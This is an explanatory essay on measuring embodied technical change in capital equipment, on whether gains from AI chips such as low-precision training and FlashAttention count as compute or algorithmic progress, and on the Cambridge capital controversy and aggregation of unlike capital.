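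Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, also used Gordon's prices, but estimated that new equipment accounted for 58 per cent of the growth in US consumption per hour worked between 1954 and 1990. In their model, output per hour grows at the same rate as consumption per hour in the long run, so the figure applies to both. According to the *Vintage Capital* entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Gordon's study led to growing support for Solow's view of investment.

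Gordon objected to this use of his index. Sakellaris and Wilson report his example of an energy price rise that leads families to buy efficient air conditioners instead of cheap, wasteful ones. The efficient models cost more to make at any given level of technology, so the shift raises the quality of what people buy without any technical advance. His index also misses some improvements because it omits many goods he lacked usable data for. The first problem overstates technical progress and the second understates it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

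### Why one study found 20 per cent and another 58

Hulten's study and the 1997 study by Greenwood and colleagues both rely on Gordon's prices, so different prices explain little of the gap between them. Sakellaris and Wilson list three differences in method that matter more. Greenwood and colleagues did not adjust output for quality. They measured output by value added, which leaves out the value of purchased materials, whereas Hulten used gross output, which includes it. They also credited embodied change with the extra equipment that firms accumulate because equipment keeps improving. The studies also cover different parts of the economy, since Hulten looked at manufacturing and Greenwood and colleagues looked at the whole private economy.

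Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, worked out how the 1997 model relates to ordinary growth accounting. He compared the model with a growth-accounting study by Jorgenson and Stiroh, but his formulas also explain much of the difference between the model and Hulten's study.

He imagined an economy with one industry that makes equipment and others that make everything else. If all the industries combine labour and capital in the same way, the 1997 study's "neutral" progress is TFP growth in the rest of the economy, and its embodied progress is how much faster TFP grows in the equipment industry. On the study's data, neutral progress was 0.39 per cent a year and embodied progress was 3.21 per cent.

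Growth accounting weights the embodied part by equipment's share of the output that the economy produces in a year, which was 7.3 per cent:

TFP growth = 0.39 + 0.073 × 3.21 = 0.62 per cent a year

Embodied progress supplied 0.23 of that 0.62, or 38 per cent.

The 1997 study instead asked how fast consumption per hour would grow in the long run. Call this rate h. If firms spend a constant share of output on equipment, their spending per hour grows at h, and each year it buys 3.21 per cent more capacity. Equipment per hour then grows at h + 3.21. With output elasticities of 0.17 for equipment and 0.13 for buildings,

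h = 0.39 + 0.17 × (h + 3.21) + 0.13 × h

This gives h = 1.34 per cent a year. Without neutral progress, h would be 0.78 per cent, which is 58 per cent of 1.34. Better equipment gets more credit in this calculation because it is weighted by how much output depends on the stock of equipment (0.17) instead of by the share of output that consists of new equipment (0.073).

Changing the question therefore lowers the answer from 58 to 38 per cent on the same data. The rest of the gap, from 38 to Hulten's 20, presumably comes from differences in industries, years and details of method. Using gross output may matter less than it seems, because it reduces equipment's weight and the residual in roughly the same proportion.

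The residual depends on whether statisticians adjust investment output, as well as the capital stock, for quality. The table applies the figures above to an economy in steady growth. All growth rates are in per cent a year, for quantities measured per hour worked.

| Adjusted for quality | Output | Inputs | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.34 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Capital and output | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
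| Capital only | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.39 |

The economy and its technology are the same in every row. With no adjustment, the residual includes the whole effect of better equipment, which is 0.55 of the 0.94 points, or 58 per cent. Adjusting both output and the capital stock, as Hulten did, lowers the residual by about 0.3 points, the amount given by the error formula from the dispute between Jorgenson, Griliches and Denison, 3.21 × (0.17 − 0.073). Adjusting only the capital stock, as Greenwood and colleagues did, leaves only neutral progress in the residual.

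Greenwood and colleagues thought the national accounts were wrong to adjust the output of equipment, and proposed valuing investment at consumer prices. Oulton rejects this for measuring output, because standard theory values each good at its own price. He accepts it for measuring welfare, because people benefit from investment only through later consumption. But a welfare measure should also subtract the machines that wear out each year, which the 1997 study did not do.

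Oulton disagrees with Jorgenson and Stiroh about prices. Their study used price indexes closer to the official ones, which imply that equipment improved only 1.23 per cent a year faster than other goods. The table gives the answers to three questions from each dataset.

| Share due to equipment | 1997 study's data, 1954–90 | Jorgenson and Stiroh's data, 1958–96 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth that took place in equipment industries | 42% | 33% |
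| TFP growth from equipment improving faster than other goods | 38% | 26% |
| Long-run growth of consumption per hour from that faster improvement | 58% | 37% |

The published figures were 58 per cent and 33 per cent. Oulton concludes that data explain most of the difference, but his own figures support this less strongly than he suggests. Starting from 33 per cent, changing the question first adds 4 points, and then changing the data adds 21. If the data are changed first, they add 9 points and the question adds 16. Averaged over the two orders, the data account for 15 of the 25 points.

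Oulton does not say which prices are more accurate. The faster-falling series is partly guesswork, because Gordon's data stop in 1983. To extend them to 1990, Greenwood and colleagues subtracted about 1.5 percentage points a year from the growth of the official index. Equipment may also become cheaper without any progress specific to equipment. If making equipment takes more capital and less labour than making other goods, rising wages alone will lower its relative price, and the calculation will count the fall as technical change.

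### Evidence from individual factories

Sakellaris and Wilson used records of 24,404 American factories between 1972 and 1996, including what each had spent on equipment in every year since it opened. They adjusted this spending for consumer price inflation but not for changes in the equipment's quality.

They illustrate the method with two plants that opened in 1980 and had bought the same amount of equipment by 1989. One made 55 per cent of its purchases in 1980, and the other made 55 per cent in 1989. If newer equipment is better, the late buyer should produce more from the same labour and materials. Plants buy equipment in bursts and at different times, so the records allow many such comparisons.

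In the preferred estimate, each year's equipment was about 12 per cent more productive than the last, several times the rate in the studies based on Gordon's prices. The estimates ranged from 8 per cent, assuming that every plant used its capital equally hard, to 17 per cent, using energy consumption to allow for differences. Progress built into new equipment accounted for about two thirds of all technical change in manufacturing.

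Hall's problem remains because the records show only the combined effect of wear and better designs. Sakellaris and Wilson took the rate of wear from the Federal Reserve, whose estimates draw on engineering knowledge of how long equipment lasts, so their result is only as reliable as those estimates.

Studies of used-equipment prices found that a typical machine loses about 12 per cent of its value each year through wear and obsolescence together. If new designs improve by 3 per cent a year, wear must account for about 9 per cent. If they improve by 12 per cent, wear accounts for little more than 1 per cent. The gap between the price studies and the factory study therefore comes largely from different figures for how fast machines physically wear out. An earlier factory study by Bahk and Gort fits this pattern, since it assumed that maintenance fully offset wear and its results imply improvement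 of 15 to 21 per cent a year.

The factory estimates also face the simultaneity problem, because a plant that becomes more productive for some other reason may buy new equipment, which then seems better than it is. Sakellaris and Wilson's main method assumes this does not happen, though they also tried relaxing the assumption. In another test they let the elasticities differ between industries, and the estimated rate fell to 5.5 per cent with a standard error of 2.8. They distrusted this result because many of the elasticities made no sense, but its margin of error includes the 3 per cent from the price studies.

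In *Embodiment Productivity and the Age Distribution of Capital*, Whelan found that measured TFP was higher when the capital stock was older, the opposite of what a vintage model seems to predict. He suggests that economists use the wrong depreciation rates when they mismeasure improvements in quality. If they write off old machines too quickly, for instance, an economy with many old machines will seem to have less capital than it does, and its measured TFP will be too high. The age of capital is therefore a poor guide to embodied progress unless the depreciation rates are right.

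### What evidence could settle

How fast new equipment improves and how fast it wears out are both matters of fact. Engineers could measure improvement by running old and new designs on the same job, and wear by testing a sample of machines every year for lost capacity. Once the rate of wear is known, estimates of improvement of 1, 3 and 12 per cent a year imply different output from the same purchases, so at most one can be right for the same equipment over the same years.

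No test could show whether a machine that does twice the work should count as one machine or two, or whether embodied progress should get credit for the additional equipment that firms buy because equipment keeps improving. Economists who agreed on every fact about the American economy could still report a residual of 0.94, 0.62 or 0.39 per cent, and an embodied share of 38 or 58 per cent, depending on the conventions they used. If each economist stated their convention, these differences would not imply any disagreement about what happened.

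The choice of convention can still make an unexplained fact easier to see. Greenwood and Jovanovic found that when they counted better equipment as more capital, the slowdown in American productivity after 1973 became larger, because capital had grown faster than in the usual figures while output had not. They attribute the slowdown to the time firms need to adopt and learn new technology. In their simulation, equipment starts to improve by 5 per cent a year instead of 3.5, yet output per hour stays below its old trend for about thirty years. Without the learning, it catches up ten years sooner. They chose the speed of learning and adoption themselves, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work.

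Learning can also raise output when the machines don't change. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe an American cotton mill, Lawrence No. 2, that added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, although its output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Neither the number of looms nor their original capacity changed, so the growth must have come from what people did with the machines, or from some other input that nobody recorded.

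## How much algorithmic progress depends on particular AI chips?

AI chips, like the looms at Lawrence No. 2, can become more productive after someone has bought them. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that better software alone had made the company's A100 chip up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests as it was at first.

Other improvements need a new chip and a new training method together. For example, training with low-precision numbers saves little time on a chip without fast circuits for them, and those circuits are no use to a developer whose model stops learning at low precision. When the chip and the method arrive together, researchers have to decide whether to count the gain as compute or as algorithmic progress. By analogy with better machines in a factory, the gain is at least partly embodied in the chip.

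### Shorter numbers

A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Some bits hold the number's digits, and others hold an exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be. Numbers stored in fewer bits need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. But they are less precise, and most short formats cover a narrower range.

Developers used to train neural networks with 32-bit numbers. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) noted that recent chips did 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times as fast, but simply switching to 16 bits could ruin the training. At each step, training changes every parameter in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how the error responds to that parameter. Many gradients are tiny, and 16-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 0.00000006 to zero. Even a change that isn't rounded to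 zero can be lost when the chip adds it to a parameter some 2,000 times larger, because the sum has too few digits to record the difference.

The researchers, from Baidu and Nvidia, applied updates to a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and used 16-bit copies for most of the calculation. They also used loss scaling, which meant multiplying the error by a constant before computing the gradients, so that every gradient grew by the same factor, and then dividing the gradients by that constant before updating the parameters. Some networks also needed the chip to add up 16-bit products in 32 bits, which Nvidia's new Volta chips had circuits to do.

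Without the master copy, a Mandarin speech recogniser had what the researchers call an 80 per cent relative loss of accuracy. Without loss scaling, an object-detection model failed to train, but multiplying the error by 8 was enough to match the 32-bit result. A language model without loss scaling trained normally for 300,000 steps before it diverged. The researchers could imitate Volta's circuits on older chips to check the accuracy of 16-bit training, but the imitation didn't run at Volta's speed.

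Chip designers also adapted to the needs of training. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero in the original 16-bit format, and multiplying the error by 65,536, a technique called loss scaling, still left 36 per cent at zero. Many chips now offer another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has the same range as 32-bit numbers but records fewer digits, so it can represent tiny gradients without loss scaling.

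Training with 8-bit numbers required finer control over scaling. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), a single scaling factor can't correct for gradients that differ in size between parts of the network. Researchers therefore began to scale each array of numbers separately, and 8-bit training was common by 2025.

Nvidia's researchers reduced training precision to 4 bits in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers four or six times as fast as 16-bit ones, depending on the version, and 8-bit numbers twice as fast. In the NVFP4 format, a number can take only 15 values, from −6 to 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that restores their true size. To make 4 bits usable, the researchers rounded gradients up or down at random so that the errors would tend to cancel out. They also mixed the numbers together before some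 of the multiplications so that one very large value would not swamp its neighbours.

Researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters partly with 4-bit numbers, on 10 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62 per cent for a model trained with 8-bit numbers. Its final loss was slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. Training failed when the researchers used 4 bits in every layer that could take them, so they recommend keeping about 15 per cent of those layers in a format with more bits.

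Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods, but an 8-billion-parameter model still broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. When the last 15 per cent of the network used 16 bits, the model's final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above that of a fully 16-bit version, and the gap for a second model was under 0.81 per cent. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens. Researchers therefore need long and expensive training runs to find out which methods can use a new chip's speed.

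The layers that stay in 16 bits reduce the gain. If a chip does 85 per cent of the work four times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of what it was, a speed-up of 2.8 instead of 4. The higher loss reduces the gain a little more. With a scaling exponent of 0.1 and no irreducible loss, a model whose loss is 1 per cent higher would need about 10 per cent more compute to make up the difference.

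### Matrix units and transformers

Nvidia also made its chips faster by packing more arithmetic into each instruction. Dally estimates that a single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching the instruction and the numbers uses about 30. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices, or tables of numbers, uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. A chip with a fixed power supply can therefore do far more arithmetic if the program consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

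Transformers fit this condition well. Agrusa and colleagues note that most of the work of training them is matrix multiplication. A transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, whereas the recurrent networks it replaced processed them one at a time, which left a chip less to do in parallel. Volta, the first Nvidia chip with matrix units, appeared in 2017, the same year as the transformer. Nvidia later designed its Hopper chips around what it calls a Transformer Engine, which switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers during the calculation.

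The usual measure of algorithmic progress, compute-equivalent gain, misses part of this advantage because it counts operations rather than the time a chip takes to carry them out. If a transformer keeps the matrix units busier than a recurrent network does, the gain doesn't include the time saved.

### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

Dally's talk divided ten years of improvement in Nvidia's chips into four factors. The fastest chip of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion. The table also gives each factor's share of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

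| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 10% |

These are Nvidia's figures for its own products. They cover inference, not training, and give peak speeds that real programs rarely reach. Even so, the manufacturing process contributed strikingly little, given that it drove most earlier progress in computing. According to Merritt in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of the talk, Dally contrasted this with the previous generation, when engineers relied on transistors getting smaller and faster.

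The type of operation counted also changed over the decade. Dally's series starts with 32-bit operations and ends with 8-bit ones, and the last figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips if developers have set half of a model's parameters to zero. Without this sparsity, the H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 1,000 trillion 16-bit ones. Developers therefore get about 250 times the speed of the 2012 chip if they train in 16 bits, and about 500 times if they train in 8 bits. They get the full thousandfold gain only if their methods work with both 8-bit numbers and sparse models.

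Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the series to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He raised the factor for number formats to 32 because the newest chip's speed was measured in 4-bit operations, and added a factor of 2 for larger chips. At the time, developers could use 4-bit arithmetic to run models, but Nvidia did not publish its report on a long 4-bit training run until ten months later. The chips' energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold over the 12 years, so a chip at full speed uses about four times as much power as one did at the start.

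Economists have also had to choose a unit when measuring the cost of computing. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends a series by William Nordhaus that converts operations to 32-bit units. If an 8-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 32-bit one, the 16-fold gain from number formats would shrink to fourfold.

### Time and energy that an operation count leaves out

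Moving numbers often takes more energy than calculating with them. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5, and a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.7. A program that keeps its numbers close to the arithmetic circuits can save a lot of time and energy without doing fewer operations.

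FlashAttention is a well-known example. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each word in a passage with the others, and the table of comparisons can be too large for the chip's fast memory. FlashAttention gets the same result by dividing the work into blocks that fit there. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reports in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that it apparently made some training runs three times as fast, though he is repeating others' results and says he has no experience training language models. A count of operations would show no progress, because FlashAttention performs at least as many as the older method.

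Large clusters of chips have a similar problem. Dally estimated that it took 20 chips just to hold the parameters of GPT-4. Developers split each matrix across several chips and give different layers to different groups of chips, which have to wait for one another's results. Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, tends to fall as clusters grow unless engineers improve the software.

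Byrnes argues that this work is almost invisible from outside. In an example based on his figures, a company buys four times as many chips, but the extra waiting cuts utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent, so the compute it gets rises only 2.7-fold. Its engineers then rewrite the software, which restores utilisation to 60 per cent. An observer sees four times the compute, unchanged utilisation and no algorithmic progress. But without the engineers' work, compute would have been lower by a factor of 1.5, so that work supplied 29 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

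Byrnes would still count that factor as compute. He worries that a company may count it as algorithmic progress and then multiply it by the fourfold growth in compute, which gives sixfold growth when only fourfold took place. He suspects that this double counting partly explains a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. That is a guess, since Amodei did not explain how he arrived at the number. A company can choose to count the engineers' work as compute or as algorithmic progress, but counting it as both is a mistake.

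He also argues that gains of this kind run out if the hardware stays the same. Raising utilisation from 60 to 100 per cent would give only a 1.7-fold gain. But engineers have to redo much of the work for each larger cluster just to keep utilisation the same.

Whether faster software counts as algorithmic progress also depends on how researchers estimate compute. If they calculate it from a model's size and training data, the A100's 2.5-fold speed-up doesn't change the estimate, because training takes the same number of operations. If they multiply the chips' peak speed by the length of the run and assume a fixed utilisation, the estimate falls by a factor of 2.5, and the speed-up is counted as algorithmic progress.

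### One gain, two places to put it

If a developer's effective compute rises 12-fold while its training compute rises fourfold, the usual calculation gives threefold algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 56 per cent of the growth and algorithms for 44 per cent.

Suppose a factor of 2 in the compute came from switching to shorter numbers, and the old training methods would have failed with them. The developer's researchers could fairly say that compute would only have doubled without their new methods. They would record a factor of 2 for compute and 6 for algorithms, or 28 and 72 per cent of the progress. The chip designers could reply that the new methods would have saved no time without the chips' circuits for shorter numbers.

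| Who gets credit for the shorter numbers | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | 4× (56%) | 3× (44%) |
| Authors of the training methods | 2× (28%) | 6× (72%) |
| Half each, on a logarithmic scale | 2.8× (42%) | 4.2× (58%) |

The factors in every row multiply to 12, and all three rows describe the same training runs. As with Jorgenson's two accounts of capital, the total doesn't determine which row is right. A company that credited the factor of 2 to both groups would report 4 × 6 = 24-fold growth, twice the actual growth.

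Researchers could also list the shared factor separately, as 2 for compute alone, 3 for algorithms alone and 2 for the two together. They would then not have to decide whether to credit it to compute or algorithms, but they would have to measure how much of the gain needed both.

### Gains that run on any chip

Many algorithmic improvements need no particular hardware. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the formula inside its layers or the way it represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They should save a similar share of operations on any chip that can run the model, because the choice of chip hardly affects the loss when the calculation is the same. The same is true of better training text and of Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

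The usual estimates of algorithmic progress mostly exclude gains tied to particular chips, because they measure reductions in the number of operations. When new methods make it possible to use numbers with fewer bits, the gain is counted as growth in compute.

Nvidia's own figures give a rough upper limit on the gain from shorter numbers of 16-fold over ten years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so shorter numbers supplied at most 18 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. More chips, longer runs and other hardware improvements supplied the rest. If algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, counting the whole gain from shorter numbers as algorithmic progress would raise algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute from 42 to 53 per cent. Splitting the gain equally between chips and methods would raise it to 48 per cent.

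The real shift is probably smaller than 11 points, since training runs don't get the full peak gain and the chip designers deserve some of the credit. It is hard to justify counting the gain from matrix instructions as algorithmic progress, because neural networks relied on matrix multiplication long before chips had special units for it, and Narang and colleagues also used Volta's units for image classifiers and recurrent networks. Counting that gain would raise algorithms' share to 63 per cent.

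Byrnes offers an independent guess at how much software tuned to the hardware contributes. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2's performance and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold fall in cost into 6× for cheaper hardware, 5× for better learning algorithms, 8× for better data and 2.5× for optimisations such as FlashAttention. The optimisations account for 14 per cent of the fall on a logarithmic scale. He chose the factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them, so they show only that a modest contribution from such optimisations is plausible.

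### Old programs on new computers

Researchers in another field have run the kind of experiment that could replace these guesses. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran three solvers written between 1996 and 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved.

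| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted the problems that at least one solver in a group could solve, the two combinations tied at 124. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

In the table, the new computer alone added 27 problems, the new solvers alone added 41, and the two together added 138. About half of the gain therefore appeared only when both changed. Hardware gets 20 per cent of the credit if we count its contribution first and 70 per cent if we count it last.

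The size of the joint part depends on the scale used to measure growth. It is half of the growth in the number of problems solved, but only 23 per cent on a logarithmic scale, where the new computer multiplied the old solvers' total by 1.5 and the new solvers' total by 2.0. The number of problems solved is also an awkward unit because the new solvers on the new computer were already close to the maximum of 200.

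Some solvers gained much more from the new computer than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware progress. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

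AI researchers could run the same experiment with training methods and chips, measuring the time or energy needed to reach a fixed loss. Suppose all the growth in compute in the 12-fold example came from faster chips. Compared with old methods on old chips, new methods on old chips would then be 3 times as fast, old methods on new chips twice as fast, and new methods on new chips 12 times as fast. Since 3 × 2 is 6, the remaining factor of 2 would depend on using the new methods and new chips together. If the new combination were only 6 times as fast, none of the gain would depend on pairing them.

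Old chips have too little memory for large modern models, so the experiment would probably have to use small models, and its results might not hold at full scale. Researchers would also have to decide how much effort to spend adapting new methods to old chips. Fichte and colleagues had no plans to repeat their challenge soon, partly because they expected developers in an open contest to tune modern solvers for old computers, which would distort the comparison.

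Dally's talk gives three of the four results for one pair of Nvidia chips. With later software, the A100 reached up to 2.5 times its original speed, and the newer H100 reached up to 6.7 times the A100's original speed. The missing result is the H100's speed with the A100's original software. If the two maxima come from the same test, a speed of about 2.7 times the A100's original would mean that the later software helped both chips equally, while a lower speed would mean that some of the software's benefit depended on the new chip.

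## Can unlike chips be added into one quantity of compute?

Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips differ in more than speed, so anyone adding up a country's chips has to decide how many A100s count as one H100. Counting operations instead of chips avoids part of the problem, but an operation on 4-bit numbers is not equivalent to one on 16-bit numbers. Economists argued for two decades over whether unlike machines can be added into one quantity of capital. Their arguments apply to chips only by analogy, and some do not apply at all.

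### Joan Robinson's question

In a 1953–54 article, Joan Robinson, an economist at the University of Cambridge in England, complained that students learning the production function measured labour in hours, heard something about price indexes for output, and moved on before they could ask what units to measure capital in. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) describes the long dispute that followed between her allies and economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *MIT and the Other Cambridge* (Backhouse, 2014) reports that Solow and Paul Samuelson, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up her challenge and called her objections unfounded.

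Looms, lorries and warehouses have no physical unit in common, so statisticians add up their values in money. Robinson objected that those values depend on the interest rate. Economists can value a machine by what it cost to make or by what it will earn. Both methods need an interest rate, because making the machine takes time and its earnings arrive in the future.

For example, suppose one machine requires $100 of labour one year before it is ready, and another requires $100 of labour five years before. At an interest rate of zero, each is worth $100. At 10 per cent they are worth $110 and $161, and at 20 per cent $120 and $249. A firm that owns one of each therefore has $200, $271 or $369 of capital, depending on the rate, although the machines are the same. The machine that takes five years is worth the same as the other at a rate of zero, and about twice as much at 20 per cent. Correcting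 for inflation does not help, because the corrected figure is still a sum of values that depend on the interest rate.

Robinson thought this undermined the usual explanation of profits, in which the quantity of capital determines its marginal product and the marginal product determines the rate of return. If economists need the rate of return to calculate the quantity, the reasoning is circular. This is less of a problem for growth accounting, because Solow took income shares from the national accounts and did not try to explain them. But he still needed a measure of total capital whose growth was meaningful.

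### Reswitching

If a lower interest rate always led firms to use more capital per worker, economists could at least rank methods of production by how much capital they use. Samuelson showed in 1966 that they cannot always do so. In his example, which Cohen and Harcourt reproduce, there are two ways to make champagne from free grapes. The first uses 7 units of labour to make brandy, two periods before the champagne is ready. The second uses 2 units to make grape juice three periods before, and 6 more to shake the wine one period before. With an interest rate of r per period, the costs are

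brandy method: 7(1 + r)²

wine method: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

| Interest rate per period | Brandy method | Wine method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Brandy |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Wine |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | Brandy |

With no interest, the brandy method is cheaper because it uses less labour. At moderate rates, the wine method is cheaper because most of its labour comes late and accrues interest for only one period. At very high rates, the wine method becomes more expensive again because its first 2 units of labour accrue compound interest for three periods. If a period lasted ten years, rates of 50 and 100 per cent per period would be only about 4 and 7 per cent a year.

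Economists call this reswitching. The brandy method is cheaper at both high and low interest rates, so one cannot tell from the interest rate which method uses more capital. Just below 100 per cent, capital per worker even falls as the interest rate falls, the opposite of what a simple production function predicts.

In 1962 Samuelson tried to show that an economy with many kinds of machine could behave as if it had only one. His proof assumed that every industry used capital and labour in the same proportions, which in effect turned the model back into one with a single good. In 1966 he conceded that reswitching might be normal in models with more than one good, and that the simple account of capital and interest "cannot be universally valid".

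The concession settled that reswitching is logically possible, but not how often it happens. Joseph Stiglitz dismissed reswitching in 1974 as empirically unimportant. Bertram Schefold argued in 2020, from data on trade between industries, that it is rare, but Fabio Petri has questioned whether such data can settle a dispute about physical quantities. Solow came to regard the whole episode as a waste of time.

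### Fisher's conditions

Even if every machine were identical, so that capital could be measured by counting machines, a production function for the whole economy might not exist. For example, an economy might have two workshops, each with output equal to the square root of the product of its machines and workers. If one has 4 machines and 1 worker and the other has 1 machine and 4 workers, each makes 2 units. If the workers change places, the first makes 4 units and the second makes 1. The economy has 5 machines and 5 workers either way, but total output rises from 4 to 5, so no formula that uses only the totals can be right for both cases.

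*The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"* (Felipe and McCombie, 2024) traces the work on this problem. André Nataf proved in 1948 that total labour and total capital determine total output, however firms divide them, only if each firm's output is the sum of a part that depends on labour and a part that depends on capital. An extra machine would then never make a worker more productive, which is implausible.

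From 1965 the economist Franklin Fisher considered a more favourable case, in which labour moves to wherever it produces most. In the example, the workers would always choose the arrangement that makes 5 units, and the totals would be enough. Fisher found that this works in general only under strict conditions:

- Firms must have constant returns to scale, or an aggregate is unlikely to exist at all.
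- Every firm must have the same production function, apart from a number that measures how efficient its capital is.
- A single total for labour requires that firms do not specialise in the kinds of worker they employ.
- A single total for output requires that every firm makes the same mix of goods.

The condition on capital is the one that matters for chips. A machine in one workshop may be worth four in another, but that ratio must stay the same whatever the workers do with the machines. Solow's vintage model makes this assumption by using a fixed allowance for better designs.

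Solow had discussed a similar condition in his reply to Robinson. Two kinds of capital can form one total if the rate at which one replaces the other does not depend on the amount of labour. Brick and wooden buildings probably meet this condition, but bulldozers and lorries do not, because how well one replaces the other depends on the number of drivers. Solow admitted that the condition would seldom hold even approximately. Daniel Wilson tested it on firm data in 2009 and rejected it. High-tech equipment tended to replace other high-tech equipment but complement low-tech equipment, so its value depended on what else the firm owned.

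Fisher argued that a production function may fit the data over a limited range, but that even as an approximation it will describe the technology well only if firms come close to meeting the aggregation conditions. He saw no reason to expect that they would.

### A good fit that proves nothing

Estimated production functions nevertheless fit national data remarkably well. Critics say this is a matter of bookkeeping. The value of output is, by definition, the sum of wages and profits:

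V = w·L + r·J

V is output in money, w the wage, L labour, J the money value of capital and r the rate of profit. Let s be labour's share of income. In growth rates, the equation becomes

growth of V = s × (growth of w + growth of L) + (1 − s) × (growth of r + growth of J)

Moving the inputs to the left gives

growth of V − s × growth of L − (1 − s) × growth of J = s × growth of w + (1 − s) × growth of r

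The left side is the Solow residual. It always equals a weighted average of the growth of wages and the growth of the profit rate, whether or not a production function exists. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year, the profit rate is steady and labour's share is 0.7, the residual is 1.4 per cent. When the shares are constant, the same equation can be rewritten as

V = B·w^s·r^(1−s)·L^s·J^(1−s)

where B is a constant. This looks like a production function with constant returns, and its elasticities equal the income shares. A regression on money values will therefore tend to find those elasticities whatever the technology.

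In a 1974 article, Anwar Shaikh invented figures for output and capital per worker that spelled HUMBUG when plotted, and gave this imaginary economy the same profit shares as Solow's data. In *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, an expanded version of the article, he applied Solow's procedure to the invented data. The fitted curve explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, with a capital elasticity of 0.34, equal to the average profit share. Shaikh also used only the profit share and the figures for 1909 to predict the curve that Solow had fitted to American data. He calculated an elasticity of 0.35 and a constant of −0.725, close to the 0.353 and −0.729 from Solow's regression.

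Solow answered that the article rested on a "misconception pure and simple". In his view, a production function works only if it fits the data on output and inputs without using the income shares. He fitted one directly to the HUMBUG data, with a steady trend for technical progress, and it explained half of one per cent of the variation. He wrote that nobody would be having the discussion if real data usually gave such results.

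Shaikh later replaced the steady trend with a wavy function of time and got a good fit again. This does not refute Solow's point, because the function has 14 constants and is flexible enough to fit almost any series. But Felipe and McCombie report that a steady trend seldom fits real time-series data well either, which weakens Solow's contrast between the real economy and the imaginary one.

Solow argued in 1987 that if the criticism were right, it would apply even to physical data from a single production process, from which economists can surely learn something. Felipe, McCombie and Mehta (2024), in *The Estimation of Production Functions with Monetary Values*, tested this with simulated firms whose true elasticities they knew. The identity problem disappeared with physical quantities, but with money values the estimates tended towards the income shares. In another simulation no production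 function existed, and money values still gave the income shares when wages and profit rates varied little between firms.

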